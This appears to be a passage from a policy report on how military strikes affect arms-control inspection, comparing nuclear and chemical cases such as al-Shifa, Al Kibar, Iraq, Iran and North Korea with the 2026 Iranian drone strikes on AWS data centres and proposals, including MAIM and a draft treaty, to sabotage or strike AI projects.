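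The same lawyers hired Kroll Associates, an investigations firm, which found no sign that the factory was heavily guarded or had closed areas. A British manager who had worked there until 1996 said that visitors could go anywhere. Kroll found no direct link between Idris and bin Laden, but it found that Idris's other businesses dealt with Sudan's Military Industrial Corporation, which the United States accused of making chemical weapons.

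The evidence suggests that al-Shifa made only medicines, but 13 samples cannot rule out that somebody once stored a few drums of EMPTA there. Idris sued the American government, but the courts dismissed the case as a political question without deciding who was right.

### What an earlier visit could have settled

Inspectors at the intact factory could have learned in a day that it made medicines. They could also have examined the production lines, compared the stored chemicals with the purchase records, and tested the drains and the soil. If they had taken samples openly and left Sudan a share of each, both governments could have checked the results.

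The ruins made a clean result much less informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outsider thinks it equally likely that the factory did or did not handle EMPTA. If it did, inspectors would find traces nine times in ten at the intact factory, but only five times in ten after fire, hoses and rain. They never find traces that are not there. After a clean result, the chance that the factory handled EMPTA is

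chance of missing the traces ÷ (chance of missing the traces + 1)

This is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or 9 per cent, for the intact factory and 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33 per cent, for the ruins. The same finding would nearly clear the intact factory, but in the ruins it would let anyone who already believed the accusation go on believing it. Traces in the ruins would have been damaging for Sudan, although it could have blamed the attacker for them, as Syria later blamed Israeli bombs for the uranium at Al Kibar.

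An earlier inspection could not have shown whether bin Laden had invested in the plant or whether Sudan would convert it later. Sudan might also have removed incriminating drums before the inspectors arrived, though cleaning EMPA out of the ground would have been harder.

Benjamin defends the strike mainly by arguing that Clinton could not wait for courtroom evidence while terrorists might be preparing a chemical attack on Americans. He cites the later testimony of Jamal al-Fadl, an al-Qaeda defector, who said the group's members had worked on chemical weapons in Khartoum. But al-Fadl was describing 1993 or 1994, before the factory opened. The timing of the soil sample also weakens the argument from urgency. If the CIA collected it two months before the strike and had it analysed a month later, the result was available in July, before the embassy bombings. The United States had some weeks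 to take a second sample or test Sudan's offer to admit inspectors.

Sudan joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 May 1999, nine months after the strike, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *Sudan Accedes to CWC* (1999) records. Membership made Sudan's chemical plants more open to inspection than they had been before the strike, but it could not restore the evidence at al-Shifa. The strike may have contributed to Sudan's joining by giving it a reason to clear its name, but Britain had been urging Sudan to join for some time, and Sudan had sent delegates to a meeting on the treaty two months before the strike.

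### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

No inspection regime covered the data centres that Iran attacked in 2026, so these attacks cannot show whether strikes end verification. They are evidence that governments now attack data centres in war. Before dawn on 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel had resumed their attacks on Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* calls this the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. Other attacks and claims followed.

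| Date in 2026 | Site | What happened | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | two AWS data centres, United Arab Emirates | drones hit both | AWS |
| 1 March | AWS data centre, Bahrain | a drone strike nearby damaged it | AWS; Iranian media say Iran meant to hit it |
| 11 March | data centre of the state-run Bank Sepah, Tehran | a missile hit it, apparently American or Israeli | press report |
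| 1 April | AWS data centre, Bahrain | a drone hit it | press report |
| 2 April | Oracle data centre, Dubai | Iran says it attacked | Iranian state media only |

On 31 March Iranian state media had also announced that Iran would target American companies, among them Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia.

The first attacks damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water from firefighting did further damage. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. AWS advised customers to back up their data, consider moving their work to other regions and direct traffic away from both countries, according to Capacity's *Data centres in the line of fire* (2026). A bank with a working copy of its systems abroad could presumably switch over quickly, while one without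 had to wait or start copying. AWS was still working on recovery on 9 March, eight days after the attack. Customers could therefore restore a service elsewhere well before anyone had repaired the building, whereas the owner of a bombed centrifuge plant cannot resume enrichment elsewhere in this way.

Data centres are easy to disable because they are large and visible, and they depend on cooling units and generators that stand in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, said that knocking out some of the chillers could take a data centre fully offline. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain, so it may have hit these buildings partly because they were undefended.

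### What the computers were doing

Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. An attack could reveal that role only if it visibly disrupted American operations, and it is not publicly known whether the Bahrain strike affected any military computing. AWS declined to comment.

The suspicion was plausible in general. Wired-Gov's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* (2026) points out that AWS hosts Maven, a system the American military uses to analyse battlefield data. American forces also reportedly used Claude, an AI model that runs on AWS, for intelligence work during the war. But this does not show that the Gulf data centres did military work. American rules require cloud companies to keep government and military data in the United States or on American military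 bases unless they have special authorisation. Researchers at the website Just Security said on 12 March that they knew of no such authorisation for Amazon's Gulf sites.

At al-Shifa, chemists could at least look for residue in the soil and drains. A computer that has run military software looks the same as one that has run a bank's, and its owner can change the software without altering the building. Evidence of how a data centre was used is in the operator's records and on the machines. A strike may destroy the machines, and customers who move their work elsewhere afterwards may erase what survives. Outsiders would then depend on records held by AWS and its customers, who have their own reasons to keep them confidential.

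## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Inspectors returned within 11 days of the 1981 strikes on Osirak. After the 2007 strike on Al Kibar, they visited once and then did not return for 18 years. North Korea belongs in the comparison because the United States considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon in 1994 and decided against it, yet North Korea still expelled the inspectors eight years later.

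| Case | Inspection beforehand | Who ended it | Length of the gap | How the gap closed | What came to light later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | IAEA checks of the reactor's fuel | nobody | 11 days | Iraq let the IAEA return | a secret enrichment programme, uncovered in 1991 |
| Iraq, war of 1991 | IAEA checks of declared material | the war interrupted it | several months | ceasefire terms gave inspectors wide powers | more than 20 nuclear sites, of which bombs had damaged three |
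| Iraq, December 1998 | UNSCOM and IAEA; searches obstructed, monitoring mostly working | UNSCOM's head withdrew his staff before the bombing, then Iraq refused them | almost 4 years | Iraq gave way to the threat of invasion | no stockpiles, but faster missile work |
| Al-Shifa, Sudan, 1998 | none | no inspection to end; the United States opposed one afterwards | permanent | it never closed | private chemists found no trace of a nerve-agent ingredient |
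| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | none at the site | Syria, after one visit in 2008 | 18 years | a new government opened the files | 73 tonnes of uranium metal |
| Syria's chemical sites, 2017, 2018 and 2024 | OPCW, amid disputes over Syria's declaration | nobody | none that the strikes clearly caused | no gap to close | dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets |
| Iran, sabotage of 2020 and 2021 | IAEA safeguards plus the extra monitoring of the 2015 deal | Iran, which withdrew the extra monitoring in steps | since February 2021 for centrifuge production | still open | not yet known |
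| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | IAEA checks of uranium and enrichment plants | the IAEA withdrew its staff, then Iran suspended cooperation | since June 2025 at the bombed plants | still open | not yet known |
| North Korea, no strike | IAEA watch over frozen plutonium plants | North Korea, in December 2002 | 4½ years, then since April 2009 | a deal in 2007, which failed | a nuclear test in 2006 |

Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025 are the only cases in which bombing interrupted inspections that were still producing useful results at the disputed sites, and a gap of more than a year followed. Al Kibar and al-Shifa were not under inspection when they were bombed.

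The length of a gap in inspections is a poor guide to the harm done to verification. Iraq shut inspectors out for less than two weeks in 1981, and they then missed a large enrichment programme for about nine years. Iraq shut them out for almost four years after 1998, but hid no nuclear, chemical or biological arsenal in that time.

### Whether the inspections would have lasted anyway

When the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, governments argued about who had caused the breakdown. China's ambassador, Li Song, called the American and Israeli strikes the root cause, according to Global Times' *China opposes US-pushed IAEA resolution on Iran, calls for return to dialogue*. Kazem Gharibabadi, by then an Iranian deputy foreign minister, complained that the attackers had disrupted verification and then used the disruption as a pretext for an IAEA resolution.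 The Western governments that sponsored the resolution blamed Iran's refusal to cooperate.

Comparing inspections before and after a strike cannot settle whether the strike foreclosed verification, because governments attack when a programme alarms them, and failing inspections are one cause of alarm. Butler reported Iraq's obstruction the day before Desert Fox began, and the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach the day before Israel attacked. Inspections in that condition might well have collapsed without a strike, so the strikes may not account for all of the later loss of inspections.

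How much of it depends on how fragile the inspections were. Suppose, with an invented figure, that inspections in Iraq had a one-in-five chance of collapsing in each year after 1998 even without Desert Fox, and would not have resumed within the period. Over the next four years, the expected number of years with inspections is

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 2.4

On that assumption, the bombing prevented about 2.4 years of inspection rather than four. If the yearly chance of collapse was one in two, it prevented about 0.9 years. The lower figure is more plausible for Iraq, which had restricted or halted the inspectors' work twice in the three months before November 1998. For Iran's uranium, the higher figure seems closer because Iran had a record of admitting inspectors to its enrichment plants before the war.

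Not every strike came when inspections were getting worse. Israel bombed Osirak just as the IAEA was preparing to inspect it more often, and the 2018 missile strikes on Syria were punishment for a chemical attack, not for shutting out inspectors. A strike on a government that obstructs inspectors also does not always end inspections. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* records that in January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at Zaafaraniyah, an Iraqi plant linked to electromagnetic enrichment, to punish Iraq for failing to comply fully with UN inspections. UNSCOM and the IAEA went on working in Iraq for almost six more years.

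### North Korea, where nobody bombed

By 1994 inspections in North Korea were in a worse state than those in Iran in 2025. They had begun only in 1992, and the IAEA's samples soon suggested that North Korea had made undeclared plutonium. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, North Korea refused access to two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, then refused a special inspection in 1993. At the end of that year the IAEA's director general told the Board that the few checks North Korea still allowed gave no meaningful assurance. In May 1994 North Korea destroyed part of the baseline, without any military strike, by hurriedly unloading the fuel from its Yongbyon reactor in a way that kept inspectors from establishing whether it was the reactor's first core. If it was not, an earlier core might already have supplied plutonium.

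William Perry, then the American defence secretary, said later that his government had been prepared to risk a war to stop North Korea's programme. South Korea had considered raiding Yongbyon as early as 1991, according to Fuhrmann. But Jimmy Carter's visit in June 1994 opened the way to negotiations, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium plants and promised to dismantle them eventually. The United States agreed to arrange new power reactors of a different type, totalling about 2,000 megawatts, and deliveries of fuel oil in the meantime.

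The IAEA then kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously for eight years. They could confirm that the frozen plants stood idle, but they never managed to check what North Korea had done before 1992. The Agency estimated in 2000 that this would take three to four years of work. After 17 rounds of technical talks, North Korea had not agreed even to discuss it.

In October 2002 American officials announced that North Korea had admitted to a separate programme to enrich uranium. The oil deliveries stopped, and on 12 December North Korea said it would lift the freeze. Ten days later its staff began cutting seals and disabling cameras. IAEA staff recalled that the inspectors saved the tapes and video cards from all 15 cameras, so their record was complete almost to the end. The inspectors left on 31 December (IAEA, 2002). The Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* warned soon afterwards that even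 a restored freeze would leave new doubts about how much plutonium North Korea had.

North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Inspectors came back in July 2007 under a new agreement and left in April 2009. They have now been absent for more than 17 years, much longer than after Desert Fox.

An agreement with North Korea preserved eight years of inspection at Yongbyon, where bombing would probably have ended it at once. The fuel unloaded in May was still there, so an attack that summer could also have scattered the material inspectors most needed to count. But restraint did not keep the inspectors there for good, and North Korea seems to have used the time to start enriching uranium elsewhere. Since North Korea's verification gap arose without any bombing, the bombing of Iran may not explain all of the present gap there.

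North Korea is an imperfect comparison. The United States held back partly because a war on the peninsula would have been so destructive. A government that can deter an attack has less to fear from expelling inspectors, so North Korea may have been more likely than Iraq or Iran to end inspections on its own. The possibility of an American strike may also have helped to produce the Agreed Framework, as the threats of 1998 and 2013 helped to open Iraq and Syria to inspectors.

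### Two studies of attacks on nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) examined why states attack nuclear programmes. They compiled the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found statistically that attacks and plans for attacks were more common when the two states had fought before, when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two governments' foreign policies diverged.

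The estimated effect of past fighting was 2.845, which is large compared with its standard error of 1.006. Other researchers later got the same numbers by running the same code on the same data. That confirms the calculation, but not the judgement behind each entry in the data, such as when a government had considered an attack "seriously".

In a second study, published in 2011, the same two scholars examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, from the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in Norway to Al Kibar, and judged them by how far they delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks did less, because the bombs often missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The peacetime finding rests on few cases, as Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*,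 count only Osirak and Al Kibar as peacetime attacks.

Neither study treated later inspection as an outcome. The first explains decisions to attack and the second measures delay, so an attack that slowed a programme by two years but left the IAEA without access for ten would count as a success. Their results still help with the selection problem. If past wars make a state more likely to attack, they also give the target a reason to distrust inspectors whose findings might reach that state. The same hostility can then lead to both the strike and the refusal of inspections, and a simple comparison would attribute the refusal entirely to the strike.

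Some of the ways an attack can delay a bomb also make the programme harder to monitor. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that a raid can stigmatise a programme and keep foreign suppliers away, as happened with France and Iraq after 1981. But French technicians at the reactor would have been additional witnesses. The 2011 study also found that the attacks that did cause delay came well before the target was close to a weapon, when an attack is hardest to justify in law. Inspectors do have less nuclear material to account for after an early attack. Osirak's fuel was easy to count afterwards, whereas Iran had nearly ten tonnes of enriched uranium by June 2025.

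In 2012 the two scholars thought an attack on Iran less likely than the press suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, the year before the bombing of June 2025. The scholars also doubted that an attack would work, since Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have others that were unknown, and depended little on foreign help. The 2025 bombing did more damage to the known enrichment plants than that forecast implied. Their concern about unknown sites has held up better, since the IAEA cannot say where Iran's newest enrichment plant is.

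### A simple model of warning time

Delay and detection can be put on one scale by asking how long other governments would have to react once they discovered that a state was making a weapon. The following model is illustrative, and all its figures are invented:

usable warning = breakout time − detection lag

Before a strike, a state would take three months to produce what it needs for a weapon (its breakout time), and inspectors would notice within half a month, leaving other governments 2.5 months to respond. A strike then lengthens the breakout time to 12 months.

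| Situation | Breakout time | Detection lag | Usable warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strike, inspectors present | 3 months | 0.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Strike, inspectors stay | 12 months | 0.5 months | 11.5 months |
| Strike, inspectors leave | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Strike, break-even point | 12 months | 9.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Strike, inspectors leave and intelligence is poor | 12 months | 12 months | none |

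The strike improves warning only if the new lag is below 9.5 months. With a six-month lag, the attacker gets 3.5 more months of warning than before the strike. With a 12-month lag, the attacker would see the first sign of the weapon only as the state finished it, even though the strike had quadrupled the time needed to build it.

These figures describe the day after the strike. If the state secretly repairs its plants, breakout time shrinks again while the lag stays where it is. Suppose every month of rebuilding takes half a month off breakout time. After *t* months, with a lag of six months, the warning is

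12 − 0.5*t* − 6 months

Warning time falls to its original 2.5 months seven months after the strike, and to nothing after a year. After 18 months, breakout time is back to three months, and the state could finish a weapon three months before anyone found out. If inspectors had returned in the meantime, the warning would have been 2.5 months, as it was before the strike. The attacker can lengthen breakout time by bombing again, but only if it knows where the targets are.

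How quickly a state rebuilds after a strike depends on what it had already learned to do. Braut-Hegghammer's brief for the Belfer Center distinguishes an attack on a research reactor that might one day serve a weapons programme from an attack on a state that is learning the whole process of turning ore into enriched uranium. Iraq had bought the reactor it lost in 1981 and could not replace it without France, whereas Iran makes its own centrifuges.

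An average lag can also mislead. An average of six months might mean a lag of 3.3 months in three cases out of four and 14 months in the fourth. The attacker would then usually have almost nine months' warning, but one time in four it would have none. A government that fears a single surprise more than it values extra time might reasonably prefer a near-certain 2.5 months' warning.

The model leaves out the possibility that a state gives up trying to build a weapon. Syria seems not to have tried to replace Al Kibar, and a long lag does no harm if nobody is building a weapon. Warning also does little good if governments would not act on it. North Korea, for example, openly expelled its inspectors, which gave the world almost four years' notice of its first test.

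### What decides whether inspectors return

Inspectors have gained most where the government that hid the programme fell, as in Iraq in 2003 and Syria in 2024. Grossi told the IAEA's General Conference in September 2026 that Syria's openness and cooperation had resolved its case, according to *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. Iraq in 1991 was a halfway case, because defeat forced Saddam to accept inspectors but left him in power to obstruct them.

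A threat of attack can get inspectors into a country or help keep them out. In Iraq in 1998 and 2002, and probably in Syria in 2013, it got them in because the government could hope to avert the attack by admitting them. Iran has had little reason to hope for that since the second war. In September 2026 Trump said he was ready to strike the underground site at Pickaxe Mountain if a threat arose there, while the IAEA's director general reported that Iran refused to cooperate before a wider political agreement. Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said after the Board's vote that Iran would cooperate only as far as "circumstances and safety permit", according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

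Whether the baseline survives has little effect on whether inspectors return, but it largely determines what they can establish when they do. Inspectors had a baseline at Osirak but not at Al Kibar. In Iran the baseline still exists, but it becomes less useful with each month that someone could move, process or repackage the uranium.

The explanation that best fits the record is that governments let inspectors in when they stood to gain from it. Iraq gained by appearing to cooperate after the Osirak strike, as did Assad in his dealings with the OPCW. But Assad had nothing to gain from reopening Al Kibar to inspectors, and Saddam apparently saw little to gain from readmitting them after Desert Fox. North Korea let inspectors stay while it was receiving oil and expelled them within weeks of the deliveries stopping.

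Explaining a government's decision to admit inspectors by what it gained risks circular reasoning, because with fewer than ten cases it is easy to find some gain in each. The threat of renewed attack also explains Iraq's conduct after 1998 and Iran's after 2025 nearly as well as the lack of a reward does, since both governments faced an enemy that had talked of removing them. The best evidence that threats alone do not determine whether a government admits inspectors is Syria, where Assad let the OPCW in despite American missile strikes in 2017 and 2018.

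An attacker controls some of these conditions. It can aim at a single plant instead of the security services, leave stores of material alone, and make clear what the target would receive for readmitting inspectors. It cannot easily change why the government wanted the weapon, and if the motive was fear of attack, a strike will not have reduced it. The Belfer Center's *Why Do Nuclear Policies Backfire*, an interview with the scholar Stephen Herzog, cites work by David Allison and Tyler Bowen that finds that states' reasons for seeking the bomb are often misread.

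### Promises not to attack inspected sites

If fear of another strike keeps inspectors out, a credible promise not to strike should help them return. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a government could then safely allow more openness. States have made such promises in several forms, but few have tied them to inspection.

India and Pakistan signed the most specific agreement against attacks on nuclear sites in December 1988. Each undertook not to attack the other's nuclear installations or help anyone else do so. The term covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of nuclear material. Every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of these places with their coordinates, the kind of target list that Iran accuses inspectors of giving its enemies.

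India and Pakistan had both come close to attacking each other's nuclear sites before they agreed not to. According to Fuhrmann, Indira Gandhi approved plans to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but India called off the raid at the last minute, and Pakistani officials considered hitting Indian installations during the crisis of 1984. Since the agreement took effect, the two countries have fought in 1999 and 2025, and neither is known to have bombed a listed site. It is hard to say how much of this restraint is due to the agreement, because each side could have retaliated in kind and both had tested nuclear weapons by 1998. The agreement also does nothing for verification, since no inspector checks the lists and neither country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The case suggests that rivals can safely disclose the locations of their nuclear sites when both are exposed to the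 same reprisal, but Iraq, Syria and Iran were not in that position.

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations if an attack might release "dangerous forces", such as floodwater or radiation, and cause severe civilian losses. It allows an exception for a power station that directly supports military operations. The article does not cover enrichment plants, nor did it cover Osirak or Al Kibar, which were not power stations. Among the Iranian sites attacked in 2025 and 2026, only Bushehr, where inspectors have been able to return most often, clearly falls under the article. The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, and Iran signed it but never ratified it.

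The IAEA's General Conference, in which all member states sit, has gone further. Its resolutions of 1985 and 1990 treat an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility as a violation of the UN Charter and international law. The 1990 resolution adds that an attack on a safeguarded facility would require the Security Council to act immediately. Neither resolution is binding, and the Council took no action against the attackers in 2025. Fuhrmann notes that in the 1980s Iraq repeatedly bombed the Bushehr power station, then under construction, despite an IAEA resolution against such attacks that Iran had backed.

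In September 2025 Iran tried to renew the rule. L'Orient Today's *Iran withdraws draft resolution to ban attacks on nuclear facilities* lists Belarus, China, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela as co-sponsors of the draft, and Naharnet's *Iran withdraws resolution banning attacks on nuclear sites following US pressure* also lists Cuba and Zimbabwe. The draft condemned the attacks of June 2025 as a clear violation of international law and required all states not to attack or threaten to attack other countries' peaceful nuclear facilities. According to Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2025), it also declared that countries with peaceful programmes were entitled to assurances that they could use them safely.

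Iran never put the draft to a vote. Ynetnews' *Iran pulls resolution banning strikes on nuclear sites after US push* reports that Najafi said many governments had told him they were under severe American pressure not to support it, and that he asked the conference to postpone the matter for a year. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, accused Washington of using its influence over the Agency's budget. The Siasat Daily's *Iran drops IAEA resolution against attacks on nuclear facilities amid US lobbying* reports that the American representative, Howard Solomon, objected to the draft's account of events. The sponsors had combined a general rule with a verdict on the June war, which made it almost impossible for the United States and its allies to accept the rule. Russia was also an awkward sponsor, since its troops had seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in 2022.

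A year later Iran called for "zero tolerance" of attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities and warned that such attacks could undermine safeguards, according to Press TV's *Iran calls for ‘zero-tolerance’ policy on attacks against nuclear facilities at IAEA* (2026). It is unclear whether the postponed draft came to a vote. Russia's mission in Vienna said the IAEA's General Conference failed that month to adopt any of its five traditional resolutions.

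The evidence on whether condemnation restrains attackers is mixed. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of international condemnation did not deter states from attacking, and that states accept serious consequences when a programme frightens them enough. Some leaders have nevertheless given condemnation as a reason not to attack. Indian officials feared it if they bombed Kahuta, and George W. Bush wrote that an unannounced raid on Al Kibar would cause "severe blowback". Israel then carried out the raid itself, and few governments criticised it. Fear of condemnation seems to restrain worried states that have other options much more than states that believe their survival is at stake.

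A promise not to bomb a site could do more for inspection if it held only while inspectors had full access to the site and found no diversion. A government that shut them out would then lose its protection. A rule that protects every peaceful facility gives no such incentive, because it also covers plants that shut inspectors out. Iran's 2025 draft did single out facilities under IAEA safeguards, but a plant can be under safeguards on paper for years without a visit, and Fordow is now under safeguards without being visited.

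A conditional promise would face two difficulties. First, a government could comply fully at the protected sites and build its weapon elsewhere, as Iraq did in the 1980s and North Korea apparently did during the freeze. The attacker would therefore want to keep the right to strike undeclared sites, and the other government would fear that the attacker might call any site undeclared. Second, the promise would have to come from the states most likely to attack. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian plants that inspectors had visited days earlier, so a new assurance from either would need backing, such as a Security Council resolution or concessions that Iran could keep if the attacks resumed.

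## Proposals to strike AI data centres and what they say about inspection

Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf during a wider war, but no government is known to have attacked a data centre to stop a rival from training an AI model. Since 2025, several strategists have argued that governments might do so or should prepare for it. Some of them expect the threat of attack to lead to inspections of AI projects, but few have considered what inspectors could do after an attack.

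### Why a government might attack an AI project

The strategists are mostly worried about AI more capable than today's. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence would be far more capable than people at every intellectual task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, drafted a treaty to prevent it and explain their reasons in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

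A government might fear that a rival would use such a system to dominate everyone else, or that the rival would lose control of it. Scher and colleagues think loss of control could cause human extinction, whoever built the system and for whatever purpose. Israel bombed Osirak because it distrusted Iraq's intentions, but a government worried about loss of control would have reason to stop even a project it believed to be well meant. Proof of peaceful purpose, which nuclear safeguards try to provide, would not reassure it, so inspectors would have to establish what the developer was training.

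*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, expects competition between the United States and China to intensify as AGI approaches. The state that is behind may have the stronger motive to attack. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an online analysis that models attacks on a country's computing power, uses China as its example because the United States has far more computing power and China is set to lose the race by most measures.

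Stokes is less sure that the race has a winner, because he thinks AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and might fail. If he is right, a government that fell behind would have less need to act quickly and less reason to risk a war.

### MAIM and the leverage claim

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the world is already close to MAIM, because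 AI projects are easy to disrupt.

The response would follow an escalation ladder, from espionage to covert tampering that spoils a training run, then to open cyberattacks, and finally to strikes with missiles or bombs. To keep the arrangement stable, the three men want governments to make the ladder clear to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities, and make them more transparent.

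The comparison with nuclear deterrence only partly fits. Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop a rival's project before anyone has used it, which is closer to what Israel did at Osirak and Al Kibar. An attacker would therefore have to judge how far a rival had got, often from incomplete evidence.

MAIM's supporters argue that this danger gives states leverage to demand inspection. A government that expects sabotage whenever its rivals suspect the worst has a reason to let them check. The argument can be put as a simple condition, which is an illustration and not part of their proposal. A government gains by admitting inspectors if

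(*p* − *q*) × *D* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the government is attacked if it keeps inspectors out, *q* is the chance if it lets them in, *D* is the damage from an attack, and *c* is the harm from openness, including lost commercial and military secrets. Suppose, with invented figures, that *p* is 0.5, *q* is 0.1, *D* is 100 and *c* is 20. Admitting inspectors reduces the expected damage by 40, twice the harm from openness, so the government should let them in.

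Now suppose the attack has destroyed three-quarters of what the government had to lose. *D* falls to 25 and the benefit of admitting inspectors falls to 10, so the government should refuse. Even if the attack raised *p* to 0.9 by convincing the government that another was almost certain unless it admitted inspectors, it would only break even by admitting them. The government may also conclude that inspection would help the attacker choose its next targets. If that belief raised *q* to 0.4, inspection would not be worth accepting even with every data centre intact.

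An attacker could regain some leverage by threatening things it had not yet hit, such as chip factories or power stations, though this would mean escalating further. It would also regain leverage as the target bought new chips and again had something to protect. Threats probably led Syria to accept inspection in 2013, but that is not evidence that a strike would have the same effect. Iraq gave in to the threat of air strikes in November 1998, then shut inspectors out after the strikes took place a month later.

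The leverage argument also requires a believable threat, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. None of the governments bombed in the earlier cases could have retaliated on that scale. An attacker would therefore have much more to fear than in those cases, so *p* may be small, at least for kinetic strikes. Covert sabotage is more believable because it is deniable and less likely to start a war.

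Sabotage may also do less harm to inspection than military strikes do. Inspectors kept visiting Natanz after Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly made by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of its centrifuges in 2010. But the IAEA lost part of its record of centrifuge production because of the 2021 attack on the Karaj workshop, and Iran claimed that the attackers had been helped by the Agency's cameras. Equipment that monitored AI chips would be even easier to suspect, since someone might use it to gain access to the computers it was checking.

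Hendrycks and his co-authors treat transparency as a way to avoid attacks. They do not explain how inspectors would get into a data centre after an attack, or what inspectors would need to find there.

### The CNAS report of August 2026

Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting whether or when it will arrive. He considers four situations: the United States and China are both pursuing it, one of them is about to build it, only one has it, or both have it. He recommends that Washington run a scenario exercise to work out how and in what circumstances it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project.

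The press reported this as closer to a call for bombing. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes says a country whose rival is ahead could try to sabotage the rival's AGI through infiltration or cyberattack, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Kinetic attacks would be the last and most dangerous option. TechRadar's account should be read with some caution, because it also attributes to Stokes the view that AGI is inevitable, a claim he expressly avoids making. The passage on sabotage, as TechRadar quotes it, refers to "the leading state", so the same reasoning could apply to a Chinese attack on American data centres.

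The ranking does not set conditions for bombing. Stokes recommends an exercise on when and how to intervene, which suggests he thinks those questions are still open. He also recommends closer tracking of the resources that go into AGI and of how well frontier systems perform, and talks with allies and China. Tracking would help an American president decide whether to attack, and talks might make an attack unnecessary.

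None of the nine recommendations in CNAS's summary concerns inspection after an attack. Stokes frames the exercise around the decision to intervene, but the organisers could easily also ask players what they would know about China's remaining chips a month after a strike, and what they would offer Beijing to find out. A strike that looked successful on the day could leave the United States less able to tell whether China had resumed work.

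*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the report highly inflammatory and compared attacks on civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It also called for international cooperation on AI. The editorial does not establish what the Chinese government would do, but it warns that supercomputers, chip plants and power grids could all be labelled strategic threats. A government that shared this worry would be reluctant to give foreigners a list of them. Public discussion of strikes may therefore make inspection harder to negotiate, even if nobody carries out a strike.

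### The draft treaty and its enforcement terms

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with verification central to it because the two countries do not trust each other. Their treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations). Runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

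A member that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. The host country would have 24 hours to open the site, and meanwhile officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the requesting country would have to approve the inspectors. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year unless the treaty's Executive Council changed the limit.

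The Council would have to approve every challenge inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Article XII would allow any member to take "Protective Actions" without the Council's approval if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty's rules. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware, against members or countries that never joined. The Council would review the action afterwards.

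A country that could not get an inspection could thus attack the site without breaching the treaty. This would make blocking an inspection dangerous, and so would write the leverage claim into law. It would also encourage a suspicious government to act on its own intelligence when an inspection might have shown that the intelligence was wrong. Scher and colleagues try to reduce this risk with short deadlines, hoping that members will wait for a ruling. A country accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

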